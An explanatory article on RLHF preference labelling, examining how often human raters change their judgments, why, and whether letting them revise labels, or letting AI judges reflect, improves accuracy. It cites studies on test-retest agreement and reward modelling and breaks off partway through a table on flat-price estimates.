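# Letting human raters revise their judgments in AI training

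## What do raters do in AI training, and what would revising a judgment mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' behaviour. Developers use it for goals that nobody knows how to express as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or refusing a dangerous request politely. They pay or ask people, called raters, to read a model's answers and pick the better ones. A rater usually judges each pair of answers only once, and the software records the choice.

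A rater may change their mind after a few days, after noticing that a choice conflicts with an earlier one, or after learning what happened to someone who followed the advice they rated. Whether training should allow for such changes depends partly on how it uses a rater's choices.

### From a choice to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a designer has to define that reward as a number. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. No such number exists for a good letter or a tactful refusal, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds one from human comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the idea to two research groups that arrived at it independently in 2011.

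*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) details the steps Meta followed for its chatbot that year, and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the same sequence as standard. First, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. At Meta, the rater wrote the prompt, and two variants of the model each produced an answer. Suppose the prompt asks for help in getting a $900 deposit back from a landlord. Answer A is a short, fierce letter that demands the money within seven days and threatens court. Answer B is a polite letter that asks for an itemised list of deductions. The rater reads both against written guidelines, picks A, and says how strong the preference is. Meta's scale ran from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. That choice is the rater's first judgment, and the stored record of it is a label. Meta collected more than 1.4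 million of these comparisons, in weekly batches.

Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Meta made its reward models from copies of the chatbot, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

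The reward model then takes the raters' place. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In rejection sampling, for example, Meta had the chatbot write several answers to one prompt, kept the highest-scoring one and trained the chatbot on it. No human has to be present continuously, which Kaufmann and colleagues regard as key to making the method practical.

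Once a reward model has learned from a label, revising that label has no effect until someone retrains the reward model, and by then the chatbot may no longer write that kind of answer. Meta collected new comparisons before each round of training because its reward models could quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike the ones they were trained on.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The step from choices to scores rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

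P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. Suppose the reward model gives the fierce letter a score of 2 and the polite letter a score of 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so P is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%. P depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

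During training, the reward model's penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given that label. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Picking B also leads to a correction to the scores about 2.7 times as large as picking A would. An accidental click therefore does the most damage when the reward model had already predicted the rater's view correctly.

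The formula treats a label as one noisy reading of a fixed quantity. With a gap of 1, a hundred judgments of the two letters should come out at roughly 73 for A and 27 for B, in no particular order. The formula has no term for the date, how long the rater thought, or what the rater had learned since an earlier judgment. So if a rater picks A on Monday and B on Thursday, after checking the tenancy law, and both labels go into training with equal weight, the best-fitting gap for that comparison is zero and the letters count as tied. Two coin tosses that landed on A once and B once would give the same result. Treating Thursday's answer as a correction requires a decision outside the formula, and several ways of storing the two labels would allow it.

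Developers sometimes include the strength of a rater's preference in the training data. Touvron and colleagues trained their reward model to score the chosen answer higher by a wider margin when the rater had called it significantly better. The margin reflects how sure the rater felt on one occasion, which is only a partial guide to whether the same rater would make the same choice again.

Ghafouri and colleagues question the standard pipeline's assumptions that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling many labels recovers the truth where people differ. Sixty years of behavioural research give reasons to doubt that people always have a preference to capture. People construct many of their preferences while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that the training formula can still work in many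 of these cases. For example, someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on it is defensible. But they argue that a model should not learn from labels that reflect no preference, or from labels that shift with surface wording or the order of the answers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a label may reflect the rater's state while judging as well as the two answers. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these training methods, Lambert lists drift during and after labelling among the ways real preferences break the theory's assumptions. Lambert calls this instability a problem for the usual practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly later.

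### Wavering raters and divided raters

Most research on disagreement in this field concerns disagreement between different people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured agreement in two datasets where several raters had judged each comparison. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.27 in MultiPref, which has 10,000 comparisons with four raters on each, and 0.39 in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2.

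Figures like these cannot show whether individual raters were sure of themselves. Imagine that 60 of 100 raters choose the fierce letter and 40 the polite one. Every rater may have a settled view, or every rater may be undecided, with a 60% chance of choosing the fierce letter on any given day. One label per person would look the same in both cases. If the same people judge the comparison again, settled raters will repeat their answers, while undecided ones will match their earlier answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4).

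When raters waver, more time or better information might settle their judgments, and recruiting more raters will at least average out the noise. When raters are settled but divided, they will mostly give the same labels on a second look, and the developer must choose whose view to follow. Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters may also interpret the question differently. One rater may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass any test of consistency, but they are answering different questions, and the developer needs to write a clearer instruction.

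Developers can seldom tell these situations apart because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used RLHF datasets.

### What happens to a submitted label

The largest commercial developers mostly don't disclose their practices. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. People are still involved. OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), and leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) show people reading ChatGPT users' prompts for the same purpose. It is not publicly known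 whether any of these workers can reopen a judgment they have submitted.

NVIDIA has published more than most companies about how it collects ratings. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters judge each comparison independently, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three labels closest to one another and used the rounded average, but discarded the comparison if those three were more than 2 points apart. If five raters gave −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, for example, the last two labels would be dropped and the comparison recorded as −2, whether the dissenters had misread the answers or spotted an error that the others missed. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for the finished dataset and 0.88 for the filtered version of its predecessor, HelpSteer2. *Diverging Preferences*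 measured 0.39 on HelpSteer2 comparisons. Much of the difference presumably comes from the filter, which can raise agreement without any rater revising a judgment.

Other projects keep the disagreement between raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset in which at least ten raters judged each of 2,582 prompts, and it preserves their individual choices so researchers can study how views are distributed. This shows more fully how raters disagree with each other, but it still doesn't show how a single rater wavers.

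Many labelling operations also have a layer of reviewers. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA's vendor gave every label at least two human reviews. Guides to such vendors' software show what reviewers can typically do. Scale AI, one of the companies that recruited raters for NVIDIA, lets a reviewer accept, reject or fix a task, according to its guide *Add Review Levels*. Rejected tasks go back to the first-level workers. Encord, another supplier, lets reviewers edit pending labels but locks them after approval or rejection, although a stricter setting allows a reviewer to reopen an approved label, according to its manual. With only one review layer, reviewed work goes straight to production, including any mistakes the reviewer made, according to a guide from HumanSignal. These guides cover labelling of all kinds and don't specify which settings an AI developer would choose.

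A reviewer's correction differs from a rater's revision of their own judgment. If a reviewer changes the deposit label from A to B, the dataset now holds a different person's judgment. If the reviewer sends the task back, the rater may reconsider, or may just work out which answer the reviewer will accept. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), an account of a later Meta model, describes another kind of edit. Raters picked an answer and then improved its text, by hand or by giving the model feedback, without changing their original choice. Some comparisons therefore ended with three ranked answers: the edited one, the chosen one and the rejected one.

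*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a recent study from the software company ServiceNow and university partners, let raters revise their judgments. It asked 599 people to judge pairs of messages that an AI agent might send on a user's behalf. Each rater marked whether either message leaked private information or left out something useful, chose the better message and explained why in writing. The rater saw an AI-written list of what each message contained only after submitting these answers, and could then change any part of the judgment before saving it.

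### Five forms of second look

A second look is any occasion on which a rater judges the same comparison again. It may produce another snap judgment or a considered judgment, meaning one that the same rater gives after more time, information, argument or experience of the outcome. Much depends on what the rater gains between the two looks, as the two letters to the landlord show.

The smallest revision is an immediate undo. A rater who prefers the polite letter, B, clicks A by mistake and switches to B a few seconds later. The rater has learned nothing new about the letters and hasn't changed their mind. The undo only corrects the label to match the rater's original judgment, so it is hard to think of a reason to refuse it.

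In blind re-rating, the two letters return to the rater's queue three days later without the earlier answer, and now the rater picks B. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, had ten of its participants judge 75 comparisons again after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same side both times in about two thirds of the comparisons, a measure called test-retest agreement. The study kept the repeats out of training and used them to decide which labels to trust. Strong preferences had held up better than slight ones, so only the strong ones were used to train the reward model. This caution was sensible, because when the rater has learned nothing new in those three days, there is no obvious reason to replace the earlier label with the later one.

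In prompted revision, the rater sees an earlier answer, or a conflict between earlier answers, and may change it. Suppose the rater also compared two letters to a garage about an inflated repair bill and preferred the polite one. The rater now sees both choices side by side and is asked whether they are consistent. This adds consistency, since the rater might switch the deposit label or the garage label, or might keep both because a landlord holding someone's deposit deserves firmer treatment. PrivacyAlign used a mild version of this. Its interface displayed a dismissible warning when, for instance, a rater preferred the only message they had marked as leaking private information. A warning also hints that something is wrong, and some people will change an answer merely because someone asks about it. To measure how many, a researcher can use a placebo prompt, which invites raters to revise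 answers that don't conflict.

Revision after argument or AI critique brings in outside information. Suppose the rater reads in a critique that the seven-day deadline in the fierce letter has no basis in the law where the tenant lives. That is an excellent reason to switch to B if it is true, but the rater may switch even if it is false, since checking the law takes longer than reading the critique. Tamber and colleagues guarded against this by keeping judgments about privacy or relevance out of the AI's list and by having raters commit to a view before seeing it. Wang and colleagues were stricter, allowing raters to search the internet but banning AI tools altogether, and Cox reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI in their work. A developer that adds AI critique to a second look is therefore allowing, under controlled conditions, a kind of help that others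 ban.

Hindsight feedback is a judgment given after the rater has seen a real or simulated outcome of acting on the answer. For example, the tenant sends the fierce letter, the landlord hands the matter to a lawyer, and four months later the tenant gets back $400 of the $900. After learning this, the rater prefers the polite letter. Hindsight feedback can draw on facts that the rater could not have found by rereading, such as how this landlord responds to a threat. But a rater who has seen only the outcome of the fierce letter still has to guess whether the polite one would have brought the whole $900 within a week or gone unanswered.

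## How often do raters give a different answer when asked again?

Raters often change their answers even when they have learned nothing new. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports two-thirds agreement, which is closer to the 50% expected from coin tosses than to perfect consistency.

Psychologists use the term "preference reversal" when a person changes which option they favour. This can happen when the person is asked again on another day or in another form. For example, a rater might choose the fierce letter to the landlord on Monday, then choose the polite one when asked the same question on Thursday. Or the rater might choose the fierce letter on Monday, then score the letters one at a time that afternoon and give the fierce one 5 out of 7 and the polite one 6. Even a rater with very steady views might reverse their preference in this second way, because a letter can make a different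 impression when read alone than when read beside another.

There is little evidence on either kind of reversal. Researchers routinely report how well raters agree with each other, but *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed language research and found that few researchers report how well raters agree with themselves.

### The same question on another day

In that study, the ten raters who returned after three days preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first rated one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had rated it slightly better. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, so at most 32% of the choices flipped from one answer to the other.

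With a sample this small, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and larger if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. On these numbers alone, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The comparisons were also probably easier than most. For each person, an AI model screened 100 pairs of answers and kept the 15 that differed most in substance, so the raters saw few of the near-identical pairs that are hardest to tell apart.

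Hidden repeats in other tasks have given somewhat higher figures. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied how often research papers set one idea against another for effect. Two people labelled examples, and the possible labels included "annoying". One person repeated 61 of 80 labels (76%) and the other repeated 67 of 80 (84%).

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most reassuring result, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, and showed each person three of the pairs twice. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. Of the 24 repeats, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. But the repeats came in the same round as the originals, sometimes only a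 dozen items later, so people may have remembered their first ratings. Similarity is also less a matter of taste than preference is. And on some scales, even a one-point change matters. On NVIDIA's preference scale, which has no middle option, a one-point change can move a rater from slightly preferring one answer to slightly preferring the other.

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and give each episode one of seven labels, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between readings. The episodes began in much the same places each time, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth. The labels were much less consistent, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29, although the expert had invented them. One person reading myths is weak evidence of how often paid raters change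 their minds, but the result suggests that knowing the guidelines thoroughly does not ensure consistent interpretive judgments.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a published dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them, or 20%, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Both figures can be right only if the people with the most pairs were much more consistent than the typical rater, so the 20% probably understates how inconsistent raters usually are. A 15-point difference doesn't necessarily reverse a preference, though, because a rater who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day still ranks the replies in the same order.

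### What an agreement of 68% implies

Suppose a rater has a usual view of each comparison and departs from it with probability e on each look, independently of what happened on the other look. Two looks match if both follow the usual view or both depart from it:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement of 0.68 implies that e, the chance that a rater departs from their usual answer, is 0.20, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04. Out of 100 comparisons, the rater gives the usual answer twice on 64, departs from it twice on 4, and gives one of each on 32. Nearly a third of the answers therefore change, although only a fifth of the labels differ from the rater's usual answer. An error here means only such a departure, so a rater who is always misled by a confident tone has an e of zero. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether second answers are more accurate than first ones.

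The same formula gives an e of 0.15 for the strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and 0.29 for the slight ones. With an e of 0.15, a model that always predicted the rater's usual view would match about 85% of the strong-preference labels. The study's own reward model predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which the study describes as approaching the 73.9% at which raters repeated such choices. The reward model has more room to improve than this comparison suggests, because a slip in either of two labels can make a rater's answers differ, while a correct prediction of the rater's usual view is checked against only one label.

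The estimate of 0.20 is probably too low, partly because raters who remember their first answer are likely to repeat it. If raters copied a remembered answer on a fifth of the comparisons, they must have given the same answer twice on only 60% of the others to reach 68% overall, and e would be about 0.28.

Uneven difficulty pushes the estimate in the same direction. If raters never waver on 36 comparisons out of 100 and answer at random on the other 64, their two answers will match on all 36 and on half of the 64, which again makes 68. But the average e is now 0.32. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to collect more labels, because more labels help on every comparison if each label is 80% reliable, but are mostly wasted if a third of the comparisons have perfectly reliable labels and the rest have worthless ones.

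We can't distinguish these cases by asking a rater about each comparison two or even three times. With three, all the answers would match on 52% of the comparisons in both cases. With four, the shares would be 41% and 44%, but it would take a couple of thousand comparisons to detect such a small gap reliably.

The estimate of e can also be too high if a rater's usual view changes between the two ratings, because the formula counts that change as an error. One of the two raters in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch, so the difference looks more like a shift in the rater's standard than a series of separate slips.

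Raters' judgments can also shift together. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts for how subjective they were. Their scores had barely agreed the first time, but the new scores correlated at 0.68, more closely than either rater's new scores correlated with their own old ones. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the sample included texts the two had originally scored very differently. But independent errors would not make the raters agree more with each other than with their own earlier scores, so a shared change in how they understood the scale seems more likely.

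### Close calls change most

To find out which judgments waver, researchers have to ask the same question many times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) came closest to this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, participants saw five facts about each patient, including the years of life the transplant would add and the time already spent waiting. They answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped left to right to make the repeats less noticeable.

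On the three easy repeated pairs, where almost everyone favoured the same patient, people stuck to their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided opinion. In one, the first patient stood to gain 10 years and had two elderly dependents, while the second stood to gain only 5 years but had waited longer. On these pairs, people stuck to their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time. Some individuals always gave the same answer while others split evenly between the two patients, and only 5 of the 52 people analysed never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. In research that Boerstler and colleagues cite on sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley problem, 8% to 20% of participants switched sides.

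These percentages measure how often a person makes their most common choice, so they aren't directly comparable with the 68% for AI answers. By the formula above, someone who picks one patient 86% of the time will give the same answer on any two occasions about 76% of the time. Some participants were much more consistent than others, which raises the average match rate for the contested pairs to roughly 80%. The people analysed may also have been unusually conscientious, since the analysis excluded 30 of the 82 recruits for answering too few questions.

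Haste does not seem to explain the changes. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (on the contested pairs, a median of 8 seconds against 6). The number of facts on which the patients differed had no clear effect. The closeness of the choice mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each fact, then used those weights to score the patients. On the contested pairs, participants with a smaller gap between the two scores changed their answers more (a correlation of 0.43). The test is slightly circular, because the estimated weights also depend on the inconsistent answers. But the formula predicts this result, which also fits the lower agreement on slight preferences in the memory study.

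An undo button would have prevented few of these changes. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They did so in under 2% of trials, even on the contested pairs, so those who later chose differently mostly hadn't seen their earlier choice as a slip.

Day-to-day changes in a person's answers also carry over into models trained on them. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's choices and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs. Some of the disagreement came from having so few choices to learn from, since the figure was only 88.6% for a simulated person who followed one fixed rule, but that still leaves a difference of 9 points. For models of different people,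 the figure was 73.4%, only about 6 points lower than for two sessions with the same person.

### The same answers, judged in another form

People sometimes reverse a preference when the form of the question changes, as the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971. In the typical reversal, people chose a good chance of a modest win over a small chance of a large one, but then put a higher price on the gamble they had turned down. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

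To collect training data, some developers ask raters to choose between answers, and others ask them to score each answer alone. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment for the same 500 comparisons. They converted the scores into choices, so that an answer scored 5 beat one scored 4, and found that these differed from the raters' direct choices about 59% of the time.

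Only 14% of the comparisons behind that figure were outright reversals, in which the scores favoured one answer and the choices favoured the other. In another 45%, either the scores or the choices produced a tie, but not both. Different people did the two tasks, 13 for each, so we can't tell from the conflict whether any individual reversed a preference. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement between people on the choice task alone. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and found that one person matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. By the same measure, the scores and choices matched 63% of the time. Pooled verdicts should agree more often than that, so switching between scores and choices probably added some disagreement, but people answering the same question also disagreed a great deal.

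Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a better test, in which 33 raters both scored answers from 1 to 5 and chose between them, at different times and with the items reshuffled. The test used 720 comparisons from a dataset published by Anthropic. The same rater gave the same verdict in both forms 60% of the time and the opposite verdict 12% of the time. In the remaining 28%, the rater had a preference in one form but not in the other. Two different raters who both answered the choice question gave the same verdict 59% of the time and opposite verdicts 19% of the time. Some of the 12% of opposite verdicts from the same rater would presumably have occurred even if the question had stayed the same, because time passed between the tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not repeat either task unchanged, so we can't tell how many.

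Whether people score answers or choose between them can affect which chatbot looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both generated by an AI model, and used each to select a chatbot's best answers. When people judged the results by choosing, the reward model trained on choices improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the improvements were 4.3 points with the model trained on choices and 5 with the one trained on scores. A developer who both trains and tests with choices could therefore overestimate the advantage of training with them.

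Raters may also change their answers when the wording changes slightly. In PluriHarms, by Ghafouri and colleagues, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Across seven pairs of similar prompts, a rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. Some of these differences were reasonable, because four of the pairs varied a detail that ought to affect the rating, such as the age of a child at risk. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, yet the two scores still differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

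### When there is no settled preference to report

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two older explanations for such changes. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey respondents have no opinion on the issues they are asked about and answer anyway. When researchers later asked the same people the same political questions, some answers bore little relation to the earlier ones. A response with no opinion behind it is called a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and many stop doing so when the survey offers "don't know".

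The constructed preferences that Slovic and others studied have more substance, because people build them from considerations they care about. A rater may value both candour and tact, for example, and favour whichever the question makes them think of. The political scientist John Zaller described this as sampling: people hold a range of considerations about an issue, and each time they are asked, they draw on the few that come to mind most easily. Their answer can therefore change from one day to the next even though their values have not.

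To see which explanation fits AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases from PRISM into four categories. In each case, someone had scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
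| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases for their large differences, so the 57% cannot be read as the share of all labels that are non-attitudes. They also sorted the cases by their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes, largely because of how they defined the category. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical from outside. A score may also reflect what else the rater had just read, such as a rival model's warmer greeting.

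The non-attitudes may be the lesser problem for training, because erratic scores for "Hello" will mostly add noise to a judgment that few developers care about. The constructed preferences tended to involve opinions, contested values and creative tasks, where developers rely on human judgment because they have no answer key. If the rater of the Kanye West reply was thinking about balance on one day and evasiveness on another, a reward model trained on only one of the scores will learn whichever concern the rater had in mind that day.

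The scores for the echoed message suggest that inattention is part of the explanation, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits did little to explain which raters were inconsistent in PluriHarms, so a developer could not easily screen them out in advance.

The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were random noise around a shared view, removing these raters would not push the average in one direction.

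The scale's upper limit of 100 could explain at least part of this. Strict raters who score almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so they will look steadier. Some majorities would also flip because filtering leaves fewer raters to vote on each prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model, and a developer who tried it could select for strictness while intending to select for reliability.

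## Does a second look make judgments more accurate?

A rater who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake or making a new one. Researchers can tell which only if they can check the answer, as with the asking price of a flat or a multiple-choice exam question.

### The test a revision has to pass

Suppose a rater judges 100 comparisons that have a correct answer and gets 80 right. The rater then judges them all again, with no memory of the first round and the same 80% chance of being right on each. On average, the rater corrects 16 of the 20 mistakes but also changes 16 of the 80 right answers to wrong ones, so the total stays at 80 right.

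Revising judgments makes them more accurate only if changes from wrong to right outnumber changes from right to wrong. This is hard for good raters because they have far more right answers to spoil than mistakes to correct. A rater who is 80% accurate gains only if a wrong answer is more than four times as likely to change as a right one, and at 90% accuracy it must be more than nine times as likely.

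A second attempt may also be more accurate because the rater has had more practice. A good experiment therefore includes a control group that answers again without seeing the first answers. If that group improves just as much, reconsidering the first answer did not add to the improvement.

When the answer is a number, a second guess can help even if it is no better than the first, because averaging the two cancels some of the random error. The psychologists Vul and Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the US. According to Mind Hacks' *Average guesses to hit the mark* (2008), averaging in a second guess improved accuracy by 6.5% if people made it immediately and by 16% if they made it three weeks later. The benefit was much smaller in survey data analysed in Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*. People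 estimating a distance were off by 858 km on their first guess and 898 km on their second, so replacing the first guess with the second would have made the estimates less accurate. Averaging the two reduced the error to 845 km, an improvement of only 1.5% over the first guess.

### People and AI models reconsider the same questions

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) gave people and AI models the same questions twice. In the second round, they saw an earlier answer with a short explanation and could keep or change the answer.

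There were three tasks. The first was to guess the score, from 1 to 10, that went with each of 908 film reviews. The second was to pick which of four lines of reasoning led to the chosen answer, which was sometimes wrong, for each of 709 mathematics items. The third was to answer 250 questions about the timing of events in a text.

| | Film scores (squared error, lower is better) | Mathematics (correct) | Timing of events (correct) |
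|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |

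People improved on all three tasks. Their typical error on film scores (the square root of the figure in the table) fell from about 1.56 points to 1.41. On mathematics, they got rid of 5 of every 17 mistakes. They changed fewer answers than the models did, but more of their changes helped. The models were initially better than people at guessing film scores, but every one got worse after revising.

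Tao and colleagues ran a control for the models in which each model answered again without seeing its first answer. They ran no such control for people, so we can't tell how much of the human improvement came from reconsidering. Each task had only 10 to 15 people, so each person probably judged a few hundred film reviews or mathematics items in the first round and might have done better in the second through practice alone.

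Averaging could also explain the film scores. A rater who settles on the midpoint between an earlier score and a fresh impression becomes more accurate without spotting any mistake. If the random part of each score had a standard deviation of about 0.93 points, averaging would account for the entire fall from 2.431 to 1.997. A developer could get the same benefit by averaging two blind ratings.

Averaging can't explain the gain on mathematics, because two lines of reasoning have no midpoint, but practice still could. The second-round instructions also described the earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when it was the rater's own, and people may be more willing to find fault with a stranger's work. The accuracy of the majority vote on mathematics rose even more, from 90.3% to 97.6%, but the second round collected about nine labels per item against about four in the first, and majority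 votes tend to be more reliable with more labels.

### Asking an AI rater to think again

Developers also use AI models as raters, and often ask them to reflect on a verdict before finalising it. The controlled half of the experiment by Tao and colleagues suggests that this instruction does little by itself to improve accuracy. Over ten repeated runs, all five models guessed film scores less accurately after seeing their first answer than when they answered again without it. On mathematics, four of the models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse after reflecting. The only clear benefit was on the timing questions, where Claude scored 54.8% after reflecting and 53.0% after answering afresh. This result contradicts Tao and colleagues' statement that reflection never produced a significant gain.

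On mathematics, the models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. That may still not improve accuracy, because a model choosing among four options can switch from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy and picks at random among the other three options whenever it changes an answer. It has to be 12 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to keep its accuracy at 80%.

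Tao and colleagues separated finding mistakes from fixing them by telling the models whether each mathematics answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Accuracy was then 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than with reflection alone. Much of the gain came from keeping right answers, which the models did at least 97% of the time. When told that an answer was wrong, Llama and Mistral found the right one only about 17% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 41%, while guessing among the remaining options would have succeeded 33% of the time.

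On film reviews, the models were about as likely to change a good guess as a bad one. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking them to agree or disagree with the earlier score. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and did less damage, though still some.

All of these models are now old. The newest one tested, GPT-5.2, fell from 84.2% to 83.1% on mathematics after revising. Later models may do better, but until someone shows that they do, a developer has no good reason to treat an AI rater's second verdict as a considered judgment that should replace the first.

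Other ways to use a second verdict are more promising. *Rehearse* (2026) describes an AI judge that compares each pair twice, with the order of the options swapped, and gives a verdict only if both results agree. This reduced the spread between repeated runs from 5.1 points to 1.7 but left some pairs undecided. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge answers the question itself before assessing other answers. It became much better at recognising wrong answers when it knew the right one, so the method works best in subjects where the model is already strong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives the judge a written analysis of its possible biases before it decides again. The judge or a separate critic model can write the analysis, and the results from Tao and colleagues favour the separate critic.

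### Five ways to review the price of a flat

In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of second look on one task, so the simpler kinds can serve as controls for the others. They asked 643 people in the US to estimate the asking prices of 30 flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side, using details such as floor area and monthly fees. Everyone first practised on ten other flats and saw the true prices. After making their 30 estimates, people reviewed them in one of five randomly assigned ways.

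| Type of review | Estimates changed | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in consistency with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat at a time | 29% | $7,564* | $2,271* |
| One at a time, with a price predicted by software | 67% | $104,863 | $122,188 |
| Random pairs of flats | 29% | $422* | −$7,773* |
| Pairs ranked differently from most people's view | 39% | $33,132 | $26,486 |
| The same kind of pairs, with the disagreement pointed out | 43% | $28,054 | $26,314 |

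*No reliable difference from zero.

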